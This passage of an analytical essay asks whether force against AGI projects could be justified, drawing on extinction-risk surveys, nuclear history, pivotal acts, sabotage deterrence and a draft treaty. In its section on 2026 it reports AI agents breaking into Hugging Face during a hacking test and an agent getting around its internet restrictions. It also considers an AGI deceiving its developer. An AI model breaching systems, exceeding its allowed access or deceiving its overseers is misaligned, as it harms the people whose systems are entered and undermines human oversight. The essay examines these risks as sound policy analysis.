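| Research and inspection | 1,000 | 1 in 4 million |
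| A legal ban | 1 million | 0.025% |
| Force that leads to a limited war | 50 million | 1.25% |
| Force that leads to a large nuclear war | 1 billion | 25% |

The risk in the last column is what remains after milder measures have reduced it as far as possible. Counting future generations would lower every threshold, but it would also increase the harm attributed to any war that might itself cause extinction.

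Experts' estimates span nearly the whole range of this table and extend beyond it. In the best-known survey, the research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table below compares them with the 2023 results and with a forecast from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The individual estimates come from International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

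| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | AI kills everyone within a decade | About 10% |
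| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction, no date given | About 50% |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | "Doom", which people define differently | Under 0.01% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | The same | 99.9% |

Some frequently quoted figures are for limited harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10 percent for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But the examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. COVID-19 killed about 15 million people and did not end civilization. A catastrophe as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it would be far worse, but it could also leave most people alive.

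The surveys of researchers have other weaknesses. Only about a tenth of the people invited to the latest one replied. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that different people received three versions of the question, and that the median was 5 or 10 percent each time. This makes it less likely that odd wording explains the result, but it doesn't show that the people who replied were representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of people can matter. It reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average answer of about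 50 percent to a similar question.

More fundamentally, none of these numbers comes from counting cases or from a tested theory. Hinton said of his own estimate, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Price replies that people often have to act on experts' rough judgments. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers privately guessed about one in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, so the engineers were nearly right. But they knew the shuttle well and had watched it fly, whereas nobody has yet examined an AGI.

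Ord's formula gives a reason to distrust the extreme estimates at both ends. Suppose an argument implies that extinction is 99.9 percent likely, but there is a one-in-five chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 10 percent. The overall risk is then about 82 percent. Allowing for a possible flaw in LeCun's argument would raise his low estimate, and by a much larger factor.

Someone who distrusts the latest survey and divides its median by ten gets 1 percent. Under the invented figures above, that probability would justify a legal ban many times over, but not quite a war that killed 50 million people. A bare possibility, say one in a billion, would justify neither, and vaccination, colliders and the attack itself all carry possibilities of that size. AGI therefore possibly meets the severity condition. The feared harm is a more serious candidate than a reactor accident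 or a computer worm because it is unrecoverable and has a plausible mechanism, but its probability rests on judgments that differ by a factor of thousands.

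## Has anyone had the power to stop a dangerous technology by force?

Even a high risk of extinction justifies force only if force would substantially reduce that risk. Splicing a gene or inventing a cipher gave nobody the means to stop other people from doing the same, but building the atomic bomb might have. Only the United States had the bomb for four years, and some well-informed people wanted to use it, or threaten to, before the Soviet Union could build one.

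In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls this power a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. The holder must be able to defeat every rival and keep them from trying again. Bostrom thinks the first superintelligent AI's speed of improvement would largely determine whether it brought such an advantage. If it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few days, a project with a lead of a few months would finish before anyone else began, but if that took years, several projects would probably be making the transition at the same time.

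The American nuclear lead was long by this standard, lasting 49 months from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949.

### The American monopoly

The United States first tried to get an agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and inspections later. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

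Studies reviewed by Hatz attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tension, secrecy, American domestic politics and states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. One concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. That suspicion was reasonable, since other countries would have had to stop pursuing the bomb before the United States disarmed, and American scientists would still have known how to build one. A company that built the only AGI and then offered to share control of it would probably meet the same suspicion.

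The American arsenal was much smaller than most people imagined. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Combined yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

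Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers, such as 110 for 1948, but the official count is probably more reliable. The entire 1950 arsenal had less explosive power than the Castle Bravo test of 1954.

The United States would also have had trouble delivering the bombs. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, describes exercises in 1947 in which nearly half of the American strategic bombers failed to take off. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, the following year, not one bomber completed its mission. If half of the bombers carrying the 50 bombs of 1948 had taken off, and half of those had reached their targets (the second fraction is invented), about 12 bombs would have arrived.

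In May 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, examined a far larger attack, on seventy Soviet cities. According to Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, the report concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might unify the Soviet people and make them more willing to fight. The attack also would not have kept the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. Even when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it could not count on stopping its main rival by force.

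### The people who wanted to use it

Some American officers thought the country should strike first anyway. In a 1947 report on the bombing of Japan, General Orvil Anderson argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force meant to destroy you, so attacking that force is self-defense. The proliferation argument also treats building a capability as grounds for attack. But a Soviet general could have used Anderson's definition to justify attacking the American bombers.

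In December 1947 a board evaluating atomic tests in the Pacific recommended redefining aggression so that the United States could attack before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs drew Truman's attention to the recommendation and did not argue against it. Truman never adopted the policy, and he wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

The idea also attracted civilians. In a history of the period that Blackwell reviews in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, the political scientist George Quester names Winston Churchill, Leo Szilard and John von Neumann as advocates. Von Neumann was a mathematician who helped found game theory and design the bomb. Life magazine's 1957 obituary quoted him as saying in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

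The best-documented advocate is the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was famous for opposing the First World War. Lackey reconstructs his reasoning as a utilitarian argument:

1. If the Soviet Union builds atomic bombs, East and West will probably fight an atomic war some day.
2. A war in which only one side has the bomb would do much less harm.
3. If these are the only alternatives, the West should fight the one-sided war now.

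Russell hoped to avoid both wars with an ultimatum. In October 1945 he proposed a confederation of nations with a monopoly on major weapons, and wrote that war would be justified if the Soviet Union still refused to join after being given time to consider. In December 1947 he suggested telling the Soviet government that the West would go to war if it refused, and said he was inclined to think the Soviets would give way.

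Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to advocating war. Lackey calls the 1945 article a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war. He considers the condition nearly meaningless because the ultimatum demanded that the Soviet Union surrender its sovereignty. Perkins (1994) replies in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that Russell wanted the Soviet Union to give up only the right to arm and make war, and that he publicly recommended the threat while he thought it would work. In September 1945 Russell wrote privately that an American war to set up a world empire was the only thing that could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it.

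Perkins finds one clear exception. In May 1948, after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, Russell endorsed the ultimatum in a letter to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent. He added that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, which made endorsing the ultimatum very close to choosing war.

Blitz goes further in Russell's defense, arguing in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell never advocated preventive war, only a conditional threat intended to prevent war. Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, agrees with much of this but objects that it makes the policy sound too mild, since a Soviet refusal would have led to war. Russell said in 1959 that you can't threaten unless you are prepared to have your bluff called.

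Perkins's position fits the evidence best. It also shows why a threat is not an easy substitute for force. The ultimatum depended on Russell's guess about Stalin, and on the West's ability to win the war if that guess was wrong. Russell didn't know how few bombs there were. When an audience member asked in 1948 why he expected a quick victory, he answered that people who knew had told him so. Lackey suspects that the ultimatum alone might have brought the Soviet army into Western Europe.

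Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, suggested inviting the Russians to join and, if they declined, forming it without them and letting them join later. His plan would not have kept the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, but it would not have required winning a war.

### Why the United States did not attack

By 1950 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and the argument had become public. In August Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterward Anderson told an interviewer that he could break up Russia's five atomic "nests" in a week if given the order. The Air Force removed him from his post.

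That year, Time's *Background For War* set out the arguments for and against attacking the Soviet Union. The argument for attacking was that American superiority would never be greater. The United States would keep making more bombs than the Soviet Union, but that would mean little once each side had enough to destroy the other.

The case against was mostly military. Anderson's "nests" were bomb factories, and destroying them would leave the bombs that the Soviet Union had already made and hidden. Nobody knew how many there were. Time guessed between 10 and 60, but later estimates put the number at about five. While the two countries bombed each other, the Soviet army would take Western Europe, and the United States would then have to bomb its own allies, invade, or leave them under occupation. Time called the idea "military nonsense" and said that the moral question might not even arise.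 It recommended rearming Western Europe by 1953, with 60 divisions to defend it.

The United States also needed its allies' cooperation to attack. Its first plan for a war with the Soviet Union, drawn up in 1946, relied on air bases in Britain, Egypt and India, which would suffer the retaliation. In 1947, one officer published a proposal to avoid this dependence by sending the bombers on one-way missions.

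American intelligence was also poor. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, predicted that the Soviet Union would not have one before 1965, if ever, and his prediction was widely accepted. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date. A government that relied on either forecast would have planned to attack years too late. Russell, who had no access to secrets, had told the House of Lords in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need only a few years to build a bomb.

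The moral objection is the hardest to assess. Quester argues that a liberal democracy could not have begun a war of mass destruction in cold blood, and Gentile also cites the American ideal of never throwing the first punch. But the United States had burned dozens of Japanese cities in 1945. Because an attack on the Soviet Union looked both wrong and unlikely to succeed, the episode doesn't show whether moral scruples alone would have prevented one if success had looked easy, as it does for the first holder of AGI in the proliferation argument.

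### Two ways to read the outcome

This history gives critics of the argument some support. In 1948 Russell listed three possibilities if Soviet policy did not change: a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a far worse war afterward, or submission. Instead, there was a long and dangerous peace, a possibility that Perkins points out Russell had underrated. People who now say that the choice is between a pivotal act and extinction may also have overlooked a possibility.

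A defender can reply that the world accepted a risk of nuclear war that it might have avoided, and that it still faces this risk, which could be high over the next century despite the peace so far.

The decision rule supports this reply more strongly than it may seem to. Suppose that in 1948 the chance of an eventual nuclear war was 50 percent, that such a war would kill a billion people, and that an attack would kill 60 million, roughly the toll of the Second World War (the first two figures are invented). The attack would be worthwhile if it removed more than 12 percent of the risk.

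But a preventive war would have had to remove that much of the risk permanently, and Quester judges that it would have been far from a permanent solution. The Soviet Union could have started again unless somebody occupied it, and Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by 1964. An attack might also have convinced every government that it needed its own bomb. The defender is right that doing nothing carried a serious risk, but has to show that the United States could have ended it, and the American arsenal became large enough for a major attack only as the country's nuclear monopoly was ending.

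### Attacks on later nuclear programs

Since 1949 countries have used force against weaker rivals' nuclear programs several times. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi documents and interviewed Iraqi scientists, concluded in 2011 that the attack had backfired. Before the attack, Iraq was drifting toward the ability to build a bomb, using a reactor that was poorly suited to making weapons plutonium and was visited by foreign inspectors. Afterward Saddam Hussein ordered a secret uranium enrichment program for weapons, which came to employ thousands of people. War and inspections ended it in 1991. This program was larger and harder to find than the earlier one, though defenders of the raid can say that it delayed Iraq and closed off the plutonium route.

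Syria is the best case for force. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern desert that the IAEA later judged to be very likely an unfinished reactor. Syria denied it was a reactor, didn't retaliate and never rebuilt it. Israel had found the one essential site in time, and Syria had neither the money nor the expertise to start again easily.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at harmful speeds while sending normal readings to the operators. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. It probably wrecked about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before. The worm also escaped to computers in many other countries.

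The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were much larger. Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed scientists, and on June 22 American aircraft dropped their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which is deep inside a mountain. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the program. American intelligence analysts initially estimated, with low confidence, that the program had been delayed by a few months. In July, the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years.

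The IAEA estimated that before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. By the rough count of atoms used earlier, Iran had already removed more than 99 percent of the atoms it needed to remove to reach weapon grade. Iran restricted inspections after the strikes, and months later the IAEA still couldn't verify where the uranium was. The bombs badly damaged the buildings, but a small stock of material and the knowledge of how to use it are much harder to destroy.

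In all these cases the attacker was much stronger than the target, which had no nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's program in 1963 and 1964, and asked whether the Soviet Union would cooperate, but gave up the idea. The record suggests force can delay a program, and occasionally end one, when there are few sites and the attacker knows where they are. It contains no example of one country stopping all the others.

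### Would AGI supply the missing power?

The best reason to expect a decisive lead is that AGI could speed up AI research. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart, and that ability, however we measure it, doubles at a regular interval. The leader stays six months ahead, but its advantage in ability is larger if the interval is shorter.

| Time for ability to double | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
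|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

If automated research cut the doubling time from a year to a month, a modest lead would become enormous. This assumes that the follower can't steal or copy the leader's methods, and that research doesn't slow down because experiments need more chips. It is also unclear how much physical power each doubling would bring, since even if an AGI designed a weapon overnight, somebody would still have to build it.

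Leads among AI developers have so far been short. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had no clear equal for about a year. Since then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another on public rankings, and open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by a few months on Epoch AI's index. Secrecy may not lengthen these leads much. Soviet spies obtained the main secrets of the Manhattan Project despite its strict security, and Hatz cites a study in which Ord expects the key ideas behind a powerful AI to leak just as fast, leaving rivals close behind.

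Public rankings cover only the models that companies release, so a company could be further ahead than it appears. A lead that was about to grow rapidly would also look ordinary until the acceleration began. Short leads in the past are therefore weak evidence against Bostrom's fast scenario, but they are good evidence about how much time the leader would have in a slower one. The United States had a 49-month lead in nuclear weapons, a large industrial economy and an air force, and by the end of that period it had 170 bombs. A company with a four-month lead would have only those four months to find and disable every rival project.

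A company trying to stop rival AGI projects would have an easier task in some respects, because large data centers are harder to hide than bombs and an AGI might attack them through their networks. In AISI's Zero Energy test, models took over a protected but unwatched network in under a day. But disabling a data center would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere, and the most important rivals are in countries with nuclear weapons. China would probably treat an attack on its data centers by an American company as an attack by the United States. To be safe from retaliation, the company would also need its AGI to neutralize missiles on submarines and in hardened silos, and nobody has shown how to do that.

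Bostrom points out that a human organization with a decisive advantage might hesitate to use it because of moral limits, internal disagreement or doubt about the result. Truman's government had all three. A superintelligent AI acting on its own goals might not be held back by any of them. But the proliferation argument is about an AGI that obeys its developer, so people would still have to decide, probably in a hurry, whether to trust the AGI's assurance that the attack would work.

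### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival governments may not wait for anyone to reach that point. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state which sees a rival close to dominance through AI will sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying on the project and secretly sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the data center's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. They hope this threat would keep major powers from racing for dominance, since each could sabotage the others and none could expect to win. To keep the deterrence stable, they propose building data centers away from cities and making clear in advance which actions would provoke which response.

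If this is right, the first holder of AGI will not have the power that the proliferation argument depends on, because the states that are behind would stop the leader before it could stop them. They would still use or threaten force, but they would do so before anyone had AGI.

Critics doubt that the threat would be reliable. During the Cold War, each side knew when to retaliate, because nuclear explosions are hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to judge from outside when a rival's research has become dangerous, and a software breakthrough might leave no visible sign. American intelligence misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by about four years, even though building it required reactors and uranium mines. A state could therefore act too early and attack an ordinary company, or wait until it can no longer deter its rival.

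A second objection is that sabotage may only cause delay, as Stuxnet did. A developer could spread training over many sites, bury its data centers or move its most important work into secret. Researchers at RAND have also questioned whether a government would risk war with a nuclear power over a danger it could not be sure of. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that the threat of sabotage doesn't have to be perfect, since data centers are vulnerable and expensive, and that the alternative is an unrestrained race. They have a point about vulnerability, but an imperfect threat may not deter a government that believes it is only weeks from being invulnerable.

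Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, derive a different policy from the same nuclear history. They suggest that states could threaten retaliation against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers could coexist. That would protect the projects that MAIM is supposed to keep in check. If such threats worked, the leader could not safely attack its rivals' data centers either, unless its AGI could also protect it from retaliation.

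## If AGI is an exception, does it follow that one developer should use force?

A developer able to disable every rival would still have no good reason to do so if governments could stop the danger by agreement, or if the attack would do more harm than it prevented. Andrew Critch thinks that a developer could win outsiders' help by showing them what its systems can do, and that even planning an attack would make the situation worse.

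### Showing outsiders the evidence

Critch hopes a company can get help because he expects it to develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI, and to be able to demonstrate them while there is still time to bring in regulation. The company then wouldn't have to make every judgment itself and act alone at the last minute.

Critch argues that planning to use force does harm even if the company never uses it. The company would have to hire people willing to work against the rest of the world, and other institutions would stop trusting it. Employees who left would tell competitors about the plan, and those competitors, fearing for their property and perhaps their lives, would hurry to build AGI before somebody shut them down. If the company did build AGI first, it would feel pressure to strike before its rivals could defend themselves, with little time to check whether its AGI was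 deceiving it.

These objections don't count against humanity having some means of shutting down a runaway AI. A town may want police who can break down a door without wanting every householder to plan a raid on the neighbors. A public body might use the same equipment as a developer, but if it has no AGI of its own, it gives competitors much less reason to race.

The risk added by planning a pivotal act matters less when the existing risk is high. Suppose the risk that an unsafe AGI kills everyone is 20 percent, and one company's plan raises it to 25 percent by speeding up the race (all figures are invented). If the plan has a chance *s* of eliminating the risk, the remaining risk is 25 × (1 − *s*) percent, so the plan helps only if *s* is above 20 percent. If the plan instead raises the risk from 90 percent to 95, *s* only has to be above about 5.3 percent. People who expect disaster by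 default therefore find pivotal acts much easier to accept.

### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered Critch in 2022 with the example of gain-of-function research. The world had not banned it, even though scientists had demonstrated frightening results, everybody knows what a plague looks like, and no large industry depends on the work. Wentworth argued that AI would be harder to regulate because its worst problems are hard to notice and there is a lot of money in it. He asked how an AI company's demonstration was supposed to make the world's governments act together when the virologists' demonstrations had not.

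Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with those of relying on governments. He accepted that intending to act alone would cause trouble, but thought it made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", which would outweigh the trouble.

Wentworth's claim is very strong. "Multiple orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least 100, so even if a company acting alone were certain to succeed, governments acting together would have at most a 1 percent chance. If the company's chance were 10 percent, the governments' would be at most 0.1 percent. Wentworth offered no evidence for chances that low, and about a year later he conceded that he should lose some credit, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work.

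The United States has since barred federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research. But the ban came 14 years after the ferret experiments, and privately funded work remains legal. So Wentworth was too pessimistic about whether governments would act, but he may still be right that they act too slowly.

### After the chips are gone

Another commenter asked what the company would do the day after it destroyed everyone's GPUs. Every government would regard the company as an enemy. Unless it could defend itself, governments would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and resume the race with more hostility. To prevent that, the company would need an AGI able to defeat all the world's armed forces, and would then have to govern the world itself or bring existing governments under its influence.

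A defender agreed that destroying the chips once would not be enough. He suggested that an AGI might run a propaganda campaign, or release tiny machines that kept destroying GPUs and did little else. The propaganda would amount to another way of taking control of governments. Engineers would presumably look for chips that the machines failed to recognize.

This is a serious problem for the proliferation argument. A pivotal act is appealing partly because a developer might carry it out with a fairly limited AGI, before anyone knows how to align a more capable one. But an AGI that could hold off every army and run a world government would need to be trustworthy in nearly everything it did.

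A narrower attack is easier to defend. One commenter imagined a company whose safe AGI reports that a second project is one day behind and has made a fatal mistake. The AGI also reports that a cyberattack could stop that project's AI without affecting anything else. Many people would probably approve of the attack. But the company would have only its own AGI's report as evidence that the danger was real and the attack harmless, and it would face the same choice again when a third project caught up.

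One compromise is for the company to build a safe AGI, try to persuade governments, and act alone only if they refuse. This gives governments a chance to consent, but the company decides when persuasion has failed. It has a reason to decide this early, because rivals make progress while it waits.

### Force under a treaty

In the TIME article that *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* quotes at length, Yudkowsky would leave the use of force to governments. They would track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. The limits would also apply to the governments enforcing them, so that China could see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. Nuclear-armed allies would be ready to bomb a rogue data center and would accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

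Suppose such an airstrike had a one-in-ten chance of starting a war that killed a billion people, which amounts to 100 million expected deaths. Under the decision rule, and ignoring the lost benefits of AGI, a strike that halved the risk of extinction would be worthwhile if that risk was above 2.5 percent. But if the strike removed only a hundredth of the risk because many other projects continued, it would not be worthwhile even if extinction were otherwise certain. Bombing one data center therefore makes sense only if a treaty, or the threat of more strikes, restrains nearly all the other projects.

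A commenter on *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* objected that Yudkowsky would attack countries that had never signed the treaty. This is true, so a treaty provides consent only among its members. But the signatories would have set the limits publicly, so the target would know beforehand what would provoke an attack and could avoid it. A company that attacked by surprise would not have set public limits or given its target a chance to comply.

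In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a full draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop AI development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research and so lead quickly to superintelligence.

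| Subject | What the draft proposes |
|---|---|
| Decisions | A council that at first consists of the United States and China, acting by consensus |
| Training | A ban on new training runs above 10^24 operations, with approval and monitoring from 10^22 |
| Chips | Monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 |
| Research | A ban on work that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification, checked by interviews and auditors |
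| Informants | Protection from retaliation, and asylum for them and their families |
| Inspections | Access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country |
| Enforcement | Diplomacy and sanctions first, then other ways of disrupting the project |

Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach the lower training limit of 10^22 operations in about a week and the upper limit of 10^24 in two years, so a small hidden cluster couldn't get far with present methods. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10^24 operations today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to approve it. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as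 well, though they call this "normally a bad idea".

One weakness of the inspection rules is that every inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. Each country would still have its spies and satellites and all the data that the treaty's technical staff collected, and a veto would look suspicious. But the other country might have to decide whether to escalate based on a suspicion.

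Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and that earlier arms treaties show that such terms are feasible but not that they would work here. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is considered a success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. By MIRI's reasoning, a single such failure with superintelligence could kill everyone.

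### Who restrains the enforcer?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that a world government strong enough to suppress dangerous technology would itself be a catastrophic risk. He is responding to Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance. Such a government would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reason to crush dissent and hold back any invention that might strengthen its opponents. It would also want the best weapons and surveillance for itself, probably including powerful AI. Tabarrok points out that states have carried out many of history's worst massacres, and that people everywhere would suffer if a narrow group captured a world government.

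Commenters on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argued that Tabarrok overstates Bostrom's position, and that strict enforcement could be temporary and apply only to certain activities. Tabarrok answered that knowing which technologies are dangerous is not enough, because governments often fail to act on what they know. For example, economists have long criticized farm subsidies, but nearly every country still pays them.

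MIRI's draft treaty is much narrower than the system Tabarrok attacks, since it would mainly monitor chips and a limited number of researchers. Tabarrok concedes that moderate international policing might help and that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse their treaty, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

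Tabarrok's objection is strongest against a plan he doesn't discuss, in which one company uses its AGI to stop every other project. That company would have much of the power he fears, without elections, courts or a rival state to check it.

### Did anyone hold back in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause on most work with its most capable models. By December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least some of that work had evidently resumed.

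In a September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating worldwide. Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. On September 29 six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

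The American and Chinese governments also agreed in September to discuss the risks of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

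Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that AI should not take major military actions on its own. But Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He and Xi expected to meet again in December. Nothing they had announced by then limited how large an AI anyone could train or let either country inspect the other's data centers.

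Critch can point out that companies stopped some of their work after seeing what their systems could do, without anyone attacking them. Wentworth can reply that the companies chose when to stop and when to start again, and that the most powerful government involved rejects binding international rules. The two rival governments began discussing the subject only recently, so it is too early to conclude that they can't agree, and a company that attacked either of them would probably end the talks.

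| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Unknown | Companies have paused briefly and governments are talking, but no binding agreement limits training |
| Cost, if one developer attacks alone | Probably not | It would have to hold off every government and keep them from rebuilding, and planning to do so speeds up the race |
| Cost, if states enforce a treaty | Unclear | Inspections and sanctions do far less harm than war, but an attack on a nuclear-armed country could cost more than it saved |
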